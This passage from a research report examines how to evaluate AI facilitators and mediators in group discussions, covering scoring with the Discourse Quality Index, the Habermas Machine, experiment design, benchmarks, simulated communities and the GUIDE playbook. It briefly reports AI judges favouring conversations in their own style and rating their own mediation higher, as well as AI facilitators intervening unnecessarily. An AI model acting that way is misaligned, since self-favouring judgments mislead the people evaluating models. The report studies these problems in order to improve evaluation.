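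|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Chatbot against unaided reflection | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Unaided reflection against video | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The chatbot's advantage is statistically significant in the first two columns. An effect of 0.31 is modest. It means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had made no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit is concentrated in groups with opposing views. This makes sense because people who all agree have few counterarguments to respect. But only 88 groups had no opposing views, so the experiment can't rule out a similar benefit for them.

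Participants' ratings of the chatbot did not measure this gain. Most found it neutral and said it helped them think more carefully, but they might have said the same if the later discussions had been no better, because none of them had a second discussion to compare with theirs. The improvement was also in messages written to two other people, who had not seen the private conversation with the chatbot.

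The chatbot may have worked by getting people to take opponents seriously. Just before the discussion, people who had used it reported a better understanding of the other side's reasons than people in the other two conditions. Unaided reflection left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did, which fits the theory that people thinking alone mostly collect arguments for what they already believe. But the chatbot's effect could also have come from outside information, which its users were more likely to have looked up, partly because it suggested a search when they asked a factual question. There was also no condition in which a person asked the questions, so seven minutes of questions from a person might have worked just as well.

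There was no sign that the chatbot pushed opinions in a particular direction. From start to end, people's opinions shifted by an average of 0.73 points on a 7-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 with unaided reflection and 0.79 with the video. Among those who used the chatbot, more of the shift came before the discussion.

### Can an AI do the scoring?

Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot in this experiment and scored the messages. Riedl and colleagues found that people can carry a chatbot's vocabulary into their next conversation, and Gemma might favour messages that sound like its own. Li and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score everything again, and the two sets of group scores correlated at 0.88. That is reassuring, but Google makes both models, and all the estimates of the chatbot's benefit use Gemma's scores.

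The researchers also had three people score each of 108 messages and compared the human scores with Gemma's for the 89 messages that both the people and Gemma considered relevant.

| Item | Correlation | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.74 | 61% |
| Constructive politics | 0.63 | 52% |
| Respect for demands | 0.61 | 78% |
| Engagement | 0.57 | 87% |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.49 | 43% |
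| Content of justification | 0.31 | 71% |
| Respect for groups | 0.05 | 73% |
| Total | 0.70 | 15% |

The total score is good enough to compare the averages of many groups, but not to judge a single message. On respect for groups, Gemma and the human coders often gave exactly the same score, yet their scores were almost uncorrelated, probably because nearly every message is neutral about the groups concerned. They could agree on the neutral messages and still disagree about which messages were not neutral.

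Results vary a lot between settings. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) had six AI models apply the DQI to 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. The models' average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40, and for level of justification it was only 0.08. Alpha may have been low partly because the models scored passages of up to 1,500 words, which can contain dozens of speakers' turns, some well argued and some not. Alpha is also a stricter test than correlation, since it falls when one coder is consistently harsher than another. Scoring criteria that an AI had derived from similar transcripts gave a higher alpha, about 0.57.

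Low agreement with people doesn't prove that the AI is wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), Liu and Tian compared how three people and five AI systems coded messages from teachers and other educators. The AIs agreed with the people much less than the people agreed with each other. Yet an expert who didn't know which codes were human preferred the human ones 51.5% of the time and the AI ones 48.5%, a difference chance could easily explain. This was one expert and a different coding task, but it suggests that human coders can share mistakes. A good check on the reflection experiment would be to have people score many more messages from all three conditions without knowing which condition each came from.

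### Suggested messages and drafted statements

Earlier systems intervened in the conversation itself. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online political conversation an assistant that suggested messages, which the person could send, edit or ignore. The person's partner reported a better conversation, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's policy positions changed. Asking the partner made sense because the partner received the messages but had no reason to be grateful for the assistant's help. Huq and colleagues later extended the idea by testing group-aware suggestions in groups whose members could leave.

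The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It writes a statement for a whole group to endorse. Suppose the three volunteers use it to settle the question of late fees. Each writes down an opinion, and a language model drafts 16 group statements. A second model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, uses the opinions of Joy, Ines and Marek to predict how each of them would rank the drafts.

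Next, a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the three predicted rankings. It chooses the draft that would beat every other draft in a majority vote, if there is one. If the majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it also uses the size of each majority. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system produces four winning drafts this way. The volunteers rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their rankings. The volunteers then write criticisms of the winning statement, which the system uses to revise it.

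*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the prediction stage as a simulated election. Unlike a pooled reward model, this stage keeps each person's preferences separate until the vote. But the system still builds a group result entirely from individual ratings, some predicted and some real, and the volunteers never have to answer each other directly.

Tessler and colleagues tested the approach with 5,734 participants, who found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only shared their opinions. So the system did more than find popular wording, though a narrower range of opinions doesn't show whether Ines now understands why Joy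 objects to fees.

### Objections and replies

The DQI rewards a formal style of argument. Suppose Joy says, "My neighbour kept a sander for three weeks because her husband was in hospital. Are we going to fine her?" Coders would probably treat this as an illustration and give it 1 out of 3 for justification, although it might change more minds than Ines's careful message. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index ignores humour and tone of voice. Niemeyer and colleagues cite an analysis of a Europe-wide forum that rated the least educated participants as the least skilled deliberators.

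Random assignment answers part of this objection, because a bias against storytellers lowers the scores in every condition. But random assignment doesn't help if the AI changes people's style. Seven minutes with a chatbot that asks for reasons may teach people to write in a way that scores higher on the index, whether or not they listen any better. The chatbot groups showed somewhat more respect for counterarguments than the video groups, but that difference was not significant by itself. A DRI survey before and after the discussion would also help, since people can hold consistent views without expressing them elegantly.

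People may also agree because they feel pressured. If Joy gives in because she is tired of arguing, opinions converge and her concession may even earn points for constructive politics. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's related argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. But the Habermas Machine should reduce social pressure because people write their opinions and rank statements separately, and it took account of dissenting views instead of simply siding with the majority.

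Conformity can raise the DRI, although Niemeyer and colleagues argue that it should lower it, because people who give in change their preferences without changing their considerations. Before their discussion, Ines and Marek agreed far more about considerations than about options. If Marek had adopted Ines's ranking just to avoid conflict, their gap would have shrunk from 1.0 to 0.4 and the DRI would have risen. The rainforest jury began with the same kind of imbalance. Niemeyer and colleagues argue more convincingly that people answer the survey in private and gain nothing there by pretending to agree. They add that pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent. This makes it less likely that pressure explains the results, but it can't rule out that some people came to believe what the majority wanted them to.

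An AI that drafts a group's statement also shapes the group's choice, because a position that appears in none of the four drafts can't win the vote. The charity experiment suggested that even a facilitator's summaries might steer a group. Flechtner adds that high rankings could mean either that people reasoned their way to common ground or that the AI found wording nobody minds. This doesn't show that the Habermas Machine's results are wrong, and Flechtner suggests measuring the DRI to find out which happened.

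Written criticisms give members some control over the wording. *Habermolt* (2026), a later system, goes further by giving each person an AI agent that can add its own candidate statement if an important position seems to be missing. A single model no longer does all the drafting, but the agents also rank the statements, so Joy's influence depends on how accurately her agent represents her views. She may not notice if it gets them wrong. The AI Reflector drafts nothing for the group, so the members have to find their own common ground. But it chooses which opposing argument to raise with each person, and the other members never see that choice.

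## How to run a group-level test

The simplest group-level test is to give an AI to some groups but not others, then compare the groups afterwards. People in a group influence each other, so a test with hundreds of participants can provide much less evidence than its size suggests. Groups of AI agents are far cheaper to study than groups of people and can reveal when an AI behaves badly. But so far they have been poor predictors of how an AI affects people.

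### Why group members don't count separately

Suppose we ask Ines, Marek and Joy to rate the tool library's last meeting. If Ines and Marek had a row, all three scores will probably be low. We learn more from asking all three than from asking one of them, but less than from asking three people from different groups. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap as the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if answers within a group are no more alike than answers from strangers, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer.

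The design effect converts ρ into a loss of information:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of people in each group. The number of participants divided by the design effect is the number of unconnected people who would give an equally precise average. The values of ρ below are illustrative.

| | People | Group size | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of unconnected people |
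|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, some similarity | 675 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 422 |
| Groups of three, identical answers | 675 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 225 |
| One online community | 500 | 500 | 0.01 | 5.99 | 83 |
| One huge online community | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.01 | 501 | 100 |

When ρ is 0.01, surveying one community can never provide more information than surveying 1/ρ, or 100, independently sampled people. A company testing an AI in 20 communities would therefore gain little from surveying more members of each, and much more from adding communities.

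Answers given after a discussion can have a very high ρ. In the charity experiment, half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with all three members submitting the same split. If every group did this, treating the members as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. An apparent p-value of 0.001 would really be about 0.06. The safest approach is to calculate one number per group, as Córdova and colleagues did when they counted different kinds of messages in the hiring experiment.

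### When one member's AI affects the others

Giving an AI to one random member of each group and comparing that person with the other members can miss the AI's effect, because what one member receives also affects the rest. This problem is known as interference. For example, if a writing assistant makes Ines's messages warmer, and Marek and Joy reply just as warmly, all three have changed by the same amount, so a comparison between them shows no effect.

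Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose the three normally take five turns each, but only Ines has the assistant, and it makes her so fast that she takes nine turns and the others take three each. When she is compared with them, the assistant appears to add six turns per person. If all three had it, each might take five turns again.

Assigning whole groups at random avoids both errors if the groups don't affect each other. Keeping groups separate is fairly easy with strangers, although even in the charity experiment some people took part twice, so 846 people filled 879 places. Online communities often share many members, so a platform could choose communities with little overlap, or switch the AI on and off for a whole community for weeks at a time. Switching requires fewer communities, but members may keep habits they picked up while the AI was on.

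The charity experiment had a similar weakness, because every group went through all three conditions in random order. This design cancels out lasting differences between groups, such as how agreeable their members are. But a group that has just had two discussions with a facilitator may run a third without one as the facilitator would have.

| Average rise in consensus, Study 2 | No facilitator | Summarization | Principles |
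|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 25.1 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Round 2 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Round 3 | 32.9 | 32.8 | 25.7 |

In round 1, when no group had worked with a facilitator before, both AI conditions were ahead. By round 3 the lead was gone. The differences are small enough to be chance, but we would also see this pattern if groups had learned from the facilitators. Giving each group only one condition would prevent learning from carrying over between conditions, but equally precise results would require at least three times as many groups.

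### How many groups are enough

Parisi and colleagues calculated how many groups they needed with a standard formula for comparing two conditions within the same groups:

$$G = \left\lceil \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2} \right\rceil$$

*G* is the number of groups, rounded up, and *d* is the effect the researchers want to detect, measured in standard deviations of the difference between a group's two results. The accepted risk of a false alarm is α, and the power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. The *z* values come from the normal distribution. For the team's target of 80% power, the second *z* value is 0.84.

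| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned comparisons | 3 | 2 |
| α for each comparison | 0.05/3 | 0.05/2 |
| First *z* value | 2.39 | 2.24 |
| Effect to detect (*d*) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Groups required | 86 | 264 |
| People recruited | 258 | 796 |
| Groups that finished | 68 | 225 |
| Power with those groups | 69% | 73% |

For Study 2, the formula gives (2.24 + 0.84)²/0.19², or about 263.3, which rounds up to 264 groups. The paper and its appendix give the inputs but not the required numbers of groups. 258 people make exactly 86 groups of three, and 796 make 265, so the team seems to have recruited the right number of people without allowing for dropouts.

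The shortfall doesn't overturn the finding that facilitation made no significant difference to consensus. Study 2 had a 27% chance of missing an effect of the planned size, instead of the intended 20%. But even the planned effect, a *d* of 0.19, is about 8 points on the 100-point consensus scale, judging by the published standard errors and assuming a group's results in different rounds are unrelated. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the Summarization facilitator runs from about −3 to +9 points, and for the Principles facilitator from about −8 to +3. Summaries might therefore raise consensus by 5 points, an effect the study could easily have missed.

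A developer who wants to show that an AI makes no important difference needs an equivalence test. The developer chooses a margin in advance, such as ±5 points, and the AI passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. The Summarization facilitator would fail because its interval runs from about −2 to +8. This test is especially useful for possible harms, since finding no significant drop in members' sense of belonging in an experiment with ten groups is weak evidence that the AI is harmless.

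### Choices that limit what a test can show

It is better to compare three people with three people plus an AI than to replace one of the people with the AI, as happened in the mountain-rescue experiment.

A group with an AI has an extra voice, and any extra voice might change the discussion. A condition with a human facilitator helps to separate this effect from the effect of the AI itself. Alsobay and colleagues included this condition in their city experiment. The 1,475 participants included five members for each of the 281 groups and 70 more people, presumably the facilitators. Without the human facilitators, the experiment could have shown that GPT-4o got more members to contribute facts, but not that it did so more often than a person.

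Dropout is a bigger problem for groups than for individuals, because one departure can spoil the data for everyone in the group. Parisi and colleagues excluded the whole group if anyone left during a round. Study 2 lost about 15% of its groups, or about 5.3% of individuals if people leave independently. At that individual rate, a study would lose 24% of groups of five and 42% of groups of ten. To finish with 264 groups of three with 15% loss, the team would have had to recruit about 311.

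Excluding groups that members left can hide a harm by removing the groups that a facilitator annoyed most from the results. Researchers should count who left and, where possible, keep the incomplete groups in the analysis. For instance, they could count a hiring committee that fell apart as one that didn't choose the best candidate.

The length of a test also affects what it can measure. The charity discussions stopped after five minutes, so Parisi and colleagues couldn't measure whether a facilitator helps groups agree sooner. In the five-week classroom study, the teams with the inviting AI started behind and finished ahead, so a one-session test would have reversed the ranking of the two AIs.

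Measuring many outcomes makes it easy to find an effect by chance. With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if the AI has no effect. Correcting for this requires more groups. In a study like Study 2, detecting a *d* of 0.19 takes 218 groups if the researchers name a single comparison in advance, but 414 if they correct for 20 comparisons.

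Measuring only one outcome would be a mistake, since an unplanned analysis showed that charity money may have been steered. Researchers can choose one outcome to base their verdict on, report the others as exploratory, and retest any worrying result with new groups.

### Benchmarks without people

*MPCEval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, that covers conversations with three or more speakers. The model receives part of a conversation, sometimes with an agenda or descriptions of the speakers, and either predicts the next speaker and message or writes a whole conversation. The conversations come from collaborative problem-solving, film scripts and workplace messages.

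MPCEval scores who speaks, what they say, and whether it fits them. One score checks whether somebody has just addressed the next speaker by name. Other scores cover whole conversations and measure how evenly the speakers take part and how much of the agenda they cover. Zhang and colleagues found that different models did well on different measures, and that conversations written by people did not always score highest.

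This is a useful check on whether a model can follow a group conversation. An AI that can't tell who should speak next will probably interrupt people. But the evenness score only measures speakers whose lines the model wrote itself, so a model that writes a balanced chat between four imaginary colleagues might still dominate a chat with four real ones.

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests how an AI acts during a conversation. It uses six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, such as a drug company and a health insurer negotiating a contract. Claude Sonnet 4 plays all the parties, each with its own ranking of the options. Developers can plug in any AI mediator, which has to decide when to speak as well as what to say.

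After each turn, GPT-4.1 infers each party's position and rates how closely each pair agrees, from 0 to 1. The group's consensus is the average of these ratings over all pairs and topics. The main result is the average consensus over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. Liu and colleagues compared no mediator, a generic mediator, and a "social" mediator, which looks for problems such as anger or misunderstanding and chooses a mediation strategy.

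| Behaviour of the parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | +18.7 | +20.1 | +22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | +17.5 | +14.3 | +13.3 |
| No set style | +11.4 | +10.9 | +11.4 |
| Competing | +6.8 | +7.0 | +10.7 |

The figures are percentage points. The abstract highlights the social mediator's success with competing parties but doesn't mention that parties who avoided conflict made more progress without either mediator. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, made up of five runs of each of six exercises. Runs of the same exercise are likely to be similar, so the design effect applies here too.

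GPT-4.1 also rated how well each intervention addressed the group's problems. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much faster consensus rose over the next five turns. Liu and colleagues suggest that stubborn parties may reject good advice, and that good mediation sometimes brings disagreements into the open before it resolves them. Five turns may also be too few to measure a trend. Whatever the reason, a developer who chose mediators by these ratings would not have been choosing the ones that sped up consensus.

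### Judges that prefer their own style

The ratings may also be biased. When Liu and colleagues tried three models as the social mediator in one exercise, o4-mini raised consensus by 9.3 points and GPT-4.1 by 9.0. But GPT-4.1, which was also the judge, rated itself 4.84 out of 5 and o4-mini 3.87.

In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges of group talk more directly. They generated casual conversations among three AI agents and asked people and AI models which of two conversations was better. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over 319 comparisons, kappa was 0.29 between people, 0.11 to 0.18 between people and the AI judges, and 0.68 between the AI judges. People preferred conversations written by GPT-5.1 in 44% of comparisons, while the three AI judges preferred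 them in 86%, 96% and 100%.

The researchers then shuffled the messages in GPT-5.1 conversations. Two AI judges compared the shuffled conversations with orderly ones by a smaller model, Qwen 3 30B, and chose the shuffled one all ten times. People had liked Qwen's conversations least, but Samanta and colleagues don't report what people thought of the shuffled ones. Still, the judges can't have paid much attention to who was answering whom.

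Another of their tests is closer to having an AI join a group. They replaced one of three Llama agents with GPT-5.1, and two AI judges preferred the mixed group in every comparison, while people were roughly evenly split. An evaluator who asks an AI judge to compare group chats with and without an AI participant could therefore find an improvement just because some of the messages sound like an AI. Hiding the AI's messages from the judge would help, though people's replies may be hard to follow without them.

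AI judges seem to do better with narrower questions. In ProMediate, people and GPT-4.1 agreed 91% of the time about which of two excerpts showed more consensus. Scrambling some transcripts is an easy way to check whether a judge measures how well members respond to each other, since its score for that should fall if it does.

### How closely simulated groups resemble real ones

Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, estimate that simulating discussions with small open models costs about 1,600 times less than using human participants. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, built COSMOS, a simulated community of 30 agents, and ran each sequence of posts and replies twice, once with moderation and once without, keeping everything else the same.

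In one version, agents who posted something toxic received a warning tailored to their personality. These warnings reduced total toxicity by 8–11% in four of five runs, although three of those reductions met only a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1). A standard warning had less effect. Banning agents after their second toxic message cut toxicity by about half but removed 45% of all messages, many of them harmless.

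A warning reaches an agent as text in its prompt, and developers train language models to follow prompts, while people are freer to ignore a moderator or get angrier. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, private conversations with a chatbot had no measurable effect on people's later toxicity. Fidone and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare their agents' responses to moderation with people's.

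In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated 30 separate months of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They compared the results with 30 months from the real forum.

| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Users per month | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts per month | 593 | 569 |
| Comments per month | 904 | 733 |
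| Share of opening posts by the most active 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Average toxicity of opening posts | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average toxicity of comments | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The numbers of users and opening posts were close, but the researchers had set the simulation's growth and activity using data from the same forum. The other differences could mislead someone testing a moderator. The simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as the real ones, so an AI that screened opening posts would look more useful than it is. The simulation also lacked the few people who wrote much of the real forum, so a test would miss the effect of banning one of them, which could be large.

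Simulated agents may also be too agreeable. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that they used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did. An AI meant to handle conflict would have less to do in such a group.

### What a match with human results proves

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, 2026) repeated a version of the city experiment with AI agents as the members. Human groups had mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts when they had the GPT-4o facilitator. The increase was 1.0 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the members and 1.4 with a Qwen model. With a Mistral model, groups mentioned 1.8 *fewer* facts when they had the facilitator.

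Sonnet's groups mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without any help, which partly explains the Sonnet result. They could gain at most 2.8 more, so the simulation couldn't have reproduced the human result. These agents hardly had the problem that hidden-profile tasks are meant to test.

Shao and colleagues also explain why a successful match can mean little. Researchers often say that a simulation matches a human experiment if it passes an equivalence test, meaning that the difference between the two effects is probably smaller than some margin. But a fake simulation that always predicts no effect can pass as well. It does so whenever

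$$|b| + 1.645 \times SE < \delta$$

where *b* is the effect found in people, *SE* is its standard error, and δ is the margin. For the city experiment this is 2.9 + 1.645 × 0.81, or 4.23 facts. If the margin is larger than that, passing doesn't show that the simulated groups responded to the facilitator at all. If it is smaller than 1.645 × 0.81, or 1.33 facts, even a perfect simulation would fail, because the human result is too uncertain. With a margin of 3.5 facts, Sonnet and Qwen would both pass, although their effects were half the human effect or less.

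The same problem affects simulations of individuals. GPT-4 had predicted 156 effects from survey experiments, and Shao and colleagues checked which predictions were close enough to count as a match. GPT-4 matched 58 times, while always predicting zero would have matched 72 times. Yet GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results (r = 0.81), so the number of matches was a bad measure of their value.

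Simulation is most useful for finding faults in the AI itself. If a facilitator replies to every message, reveals something a member told it privately or crashes when two people post at once, developers can fix the fault before they recruit anyone. Tsirmpas and colleagues found in simulated discussions that AI facilitators kept intervening unnecessarily. Not every facilitator does this. The Principles facilitator in the charity experiment assessed the conversation about 3,000 times but posted only about 900 messages. So a fault found in simulation is a reason to check the particular model and instructions a developer plans to use.

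A good result in simulation can't show that an AI is safe for a group of people. Simulated members don't have to work together the next day, and they may share facts that a nervous employee would withhold. Evaluators have to run tests with people to find out whether members feel embarrassed, stop consulting each other or leave.

### Tools for live tests

Running live groups used to require a lot of custom software, but researchers can now use open platforms. Parisi and colleagues ran the charity experiment on Deliberate Lab, which lets people and AI agents take part in the same live discussion. Qian (2025) reports in *Deliberate Lab* that 88 experimenters used the platform with 9,195 participants over 12 months. Alsobay and colleagues built and released the Group-AI Interaction Laboratory (GRAIL) for their city experiment. It lets researchers change the task, the facts each member sees and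 the rules for when the AI speaks. They also released the experiment's 14,343 messages, so others can try a new process measure on them before paying for new groups.

A newer platform, Pairit, also lets AI agents edit shared work. In *Pairit*, Ju and Aral (2026) write that a single file specifies the whole experiment, which makes the experiment easier for another team to check or repeat. They have tested it mainly with pairs of one person and one AI, so its use with larger groups is less proven.

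Live tests are not especially expensive for an AI company. Parisi and colleagues paid participants $15 an hour, and Study 2 took about 53 minutes on average, so wages for the 675 people who finished came to about $9,000, before recruitment fees and the charity donations. Following real teams for months would cost much more, mainly because researchers would need many teams that agree to be observed.

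## Using group outcomes to choose and train models

A developer that has tested its models on live groups still has to decide how much weight to give the results relative to preference ratings. There are simple ways to do this when choosing between finished models, but all of them require a value judgment. Training a model to improve group outcomes is harder. In the most developed attempt so far, people reported less friction, but their groups did not do measurably better at their tasks.

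### Reports, floors and weighted sums

Suppose a company has two models for team chats and gives each a preference rating and a group score, both from 0 to 1. Model A has a preference rating of 0.80 and a group score of 0.40. Model B has a preference rating of 0.70 and a group score of 0.60.

The company could publish both scores and let customers choose. A team that mostly uses the AI to look things up might sensibly pick A, while a team that makes difficult decisions together might pick B. This leaves the choice to people who know the group, but many customers will never change the default, so the company still has to decide which model that should be.

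It could instead set a minimum group score, or floor, and choose the best-rated model that reaches it. With a floor of 0.5, only B qualifies. Kazeev and Phan propose a similar structure, in which developers make AI as competent as possible within limits on accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and no gain in competence can justify breaking a limit. In their scheme, an AI can always fall back on refusing a request. The equivalent for a group is to leave the AI out of the chat if no model reaches the floor.

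A natural minimum requirement is that groups do about as well with the AI as without it. If a facilitator were allowed to reduce the rise in consensus by at most 5 points, the Summarization facilitator in the charity experiment would pass, because its confidence interval went down only to about −3. The Principles facilitator would fail because its interval went down to about −8, even though its average was only 2.5 points below that of groups without a facilitator. Smaller tests usually give wider intervals and so are harder to pass, which gives the company a reason to run larger ones.

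The third option is to combine the rating *R* and the group score *G* in a weighted sum:

$$S = (1 - w)R + wG$$

If *w* is the weight of the group score, model A scores 0.80 − 0.40*w* and model B scores 0.70 − 0.10*w*. The two scores are equal when 0.10 = 0.30*w*, so B scores higher when *w* is above one third.

| Weight of the group score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
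| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A sum, unlike a floor, lets a high rating make up for almost any harm to the group. With a weight of 0.2, a model with a rating of 0.95 and a group score of 0.05 would score higher than both A and B.

The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the company notices that all its models have group scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. A's group score becomes 0.25 and B's becomes 0.75, so B now wins at any weight above one sixth. If the company kept its weight at 0.25, it would switch from A to B without having learned anything new about either model.

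No experiment can determine what the weight should be. On the original scale, a weight of one third means that a gain of 0.2 in the group score offsets a loss of 0.1 in the rating, and people can reasonably disagree about that. At present the developer decides, and a developer that collects only ratings has in effect set the weight to zero. An employer that buys the AI could decide instead, but it may care more about output than about whether its staff feel safe speaking up. The group's members could vote, but someone would still have to choose the voting rule. Großmann makes the same point about proposals to settle AI's values by a fair process, arguing that they replace the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

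Developers could reasonably set minimum standards to prevent harms that almost any group would want to avoid, and let each group decide how much weight to give group outcomes beyond those standards. Whoever decides should do so before seeing the results. Großmann warns that if we work out only afterwards what an AI was supposed to do, we can call almost any bad outcome misalignment.

### One score for twenty decisions

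In ordinary RLHF, each comparison is between answers to a single prompt, so the developer knows which answer to make more likely. A group outcome is known only at the end of a conversation. If members send 20 messages and a facilitator decides after each one whether to speak, a single score has to cover 20 decisions. The group may have done well because the facilitator asked one good question, or despite several bad ones. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

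Averaging over enough groups would reveal the effects of individual decisions, but this can take thousands of groups. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a facilitator should wait for two more messages before replying, and the longer wait changes the group score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 1,570 groups with the longer wait and 1,570 without it. The developer could vary several habits in the same groups to save money, but some habits may help only in combination with others.

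Slow effects make this worse. If colleagues gradually stop consulting each other, a developer might have to wait a month to measure the change, and 30 rounds of training would take two and a half years. The developer could instead train on something quicker that predicts the group outcome, such as a judge's opinion of each message, but the quality of the training would then depend on the judge.

### How GUIDE learned its rules

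*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026), published separately from ProMediate, combined this shortcut with lessons from recorded conversations. Its method, GUIDE, leaves the language model unchanged and improves a written list of rules, called a playbook, that the model reads before each decision.

The researchers first collected conversations from 144 groups of three. Each group discussed a contested policy, chose a charity to receive $3, and played a negotiation game. Gemini 3 Flash facilitated every conversation, using instructions the researchers had written by hand for each task. This gave them 432 conversations, along with the task results and members' survey answers. They set aside 29 groups for a final test.

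The playbook started empty. In each of 30 rounds, a language model read ten of the conversations, along with their surveys and results, and drew lessons about what had helped or annoyed people. A second step used these lessons to add, edit, merge or delete rules in the playbook.

The researchers then compared the new playbook with the previous one at selected moments in other recorded conversations. With each playbook, the model decided whether to speak and what to say, and listed the rules it had applied. An AI judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, picked the better move without knowing which playbook the model had used for each. The judge's explanations also supplied lessons for the next round.

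Another step assigned credit by labelling each listed rule as helpful, harmful or neutral to that move. This is fairer than blaming every rule involved in a bad move, which would have counted against 27 of 38 uses of rules, while separate labels counted against only 5. GUIDE deleted rules that did more harm than good and rules that the model hadn't used for five rounds.

The first version of the judge agreed poorly with people (κ = 0.29). It also led GUIDE to write a rule that the facilitator must speak after a fixed number of messages, which none of the human annotators had endorsed. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions so that it first had to classify the conversation as, for example, productive, confused or stalled, and its agreement with the majority of annotators rose to 0.70. But they seem to have revised the instructions using the same 50 decisions on which they measured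 this agreement, so agreement on new decisions may be lower.

The final playbook has 53 rules. Many are about holding back, such as staying silent while people are exchanging messages quickly or waiting when one member has just asked another a question. Others cover asking one person one question at a time and what to do when somebody leaves. The judge preferred the playbook's move to the original facilitator's in 61.4% of 736 decisions from the 29 unseen groups, counting ties as half.

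Some of the rules would be risky in other tasks. One tells the facilitator not to look for hidden disagreement when a group agrees quickly and enthusiastically, because people see doing so as stirring up conflict. But in a hidden-profile task, where members can find the right answer only by pooling facts, groups often reach the wrong answer through this kind of agreement. Another rule does tell the facilitator to question agreement that nobody has justified, but none of GUIDE's three tasks was a hidden-profile task, so the conversations held little evidence about when an unwelcome question is worth asking.

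### GUIDE in live conversations

The researchers next used the playbook with 154 new groups, who held 462 conversations on the same three tasks.

| | Handwritten instructions | Learned playbook | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger (1–5) | 1.60 | 1.42 | < 0.001 |
| Comfortable speaking (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
| Psychological safety (1–5) | 4.62 | 4.67 | 0.057 |
| Felt heard (1–5) | 4.35 | 4.40 | 0.20 |
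| All members agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% | 0.27 |
| Negotiation: reached a deal | 90.3% | 89.6% | 0.85 |
| Negotiation: shares in the deal added up | 84.6% | 76.8% | 0.11 |
| Facilitator's turns per conversation | 5.3 | 4.0 | < 0.001 |

People reported less friction, and the facilitator spoke about 25% less often and wrote 29% fewer words. The gain in comfort was tiny, and the change in psychological safety, the researchers' main measure, was not quite statistically significant.

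Members of the same group also gave more similar answers about friction, safety, comfort and feeling heard. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a fairer experience, but the answers may be more similar partly because they have less room to differ as the average approaches the end of the scale. The researchers use this argument to explain why members disagreed more about how productive the facilitator was, but it could also apply to the favourable results.

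According to the paper's abstract, the playbook "preserves" group productivity, but a non-significant drop is weak evidence of that. Based on the published counts, the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement on a charity runs from about −12 to +3 percentage points, and for deals whose shares added up, from about −17 to +2. Neither result would satisfy a floor of −5 points. Members claimed less than the available money in 12 of 138 deals under the playbook, compared with 3 of 130 before, for example by splitting $10 into shares that came to $9. The difference isn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but we might expect it from a quieter facilitator. The playbook included a rule about checking the arithmetic, but the facilitator rarely applied it.

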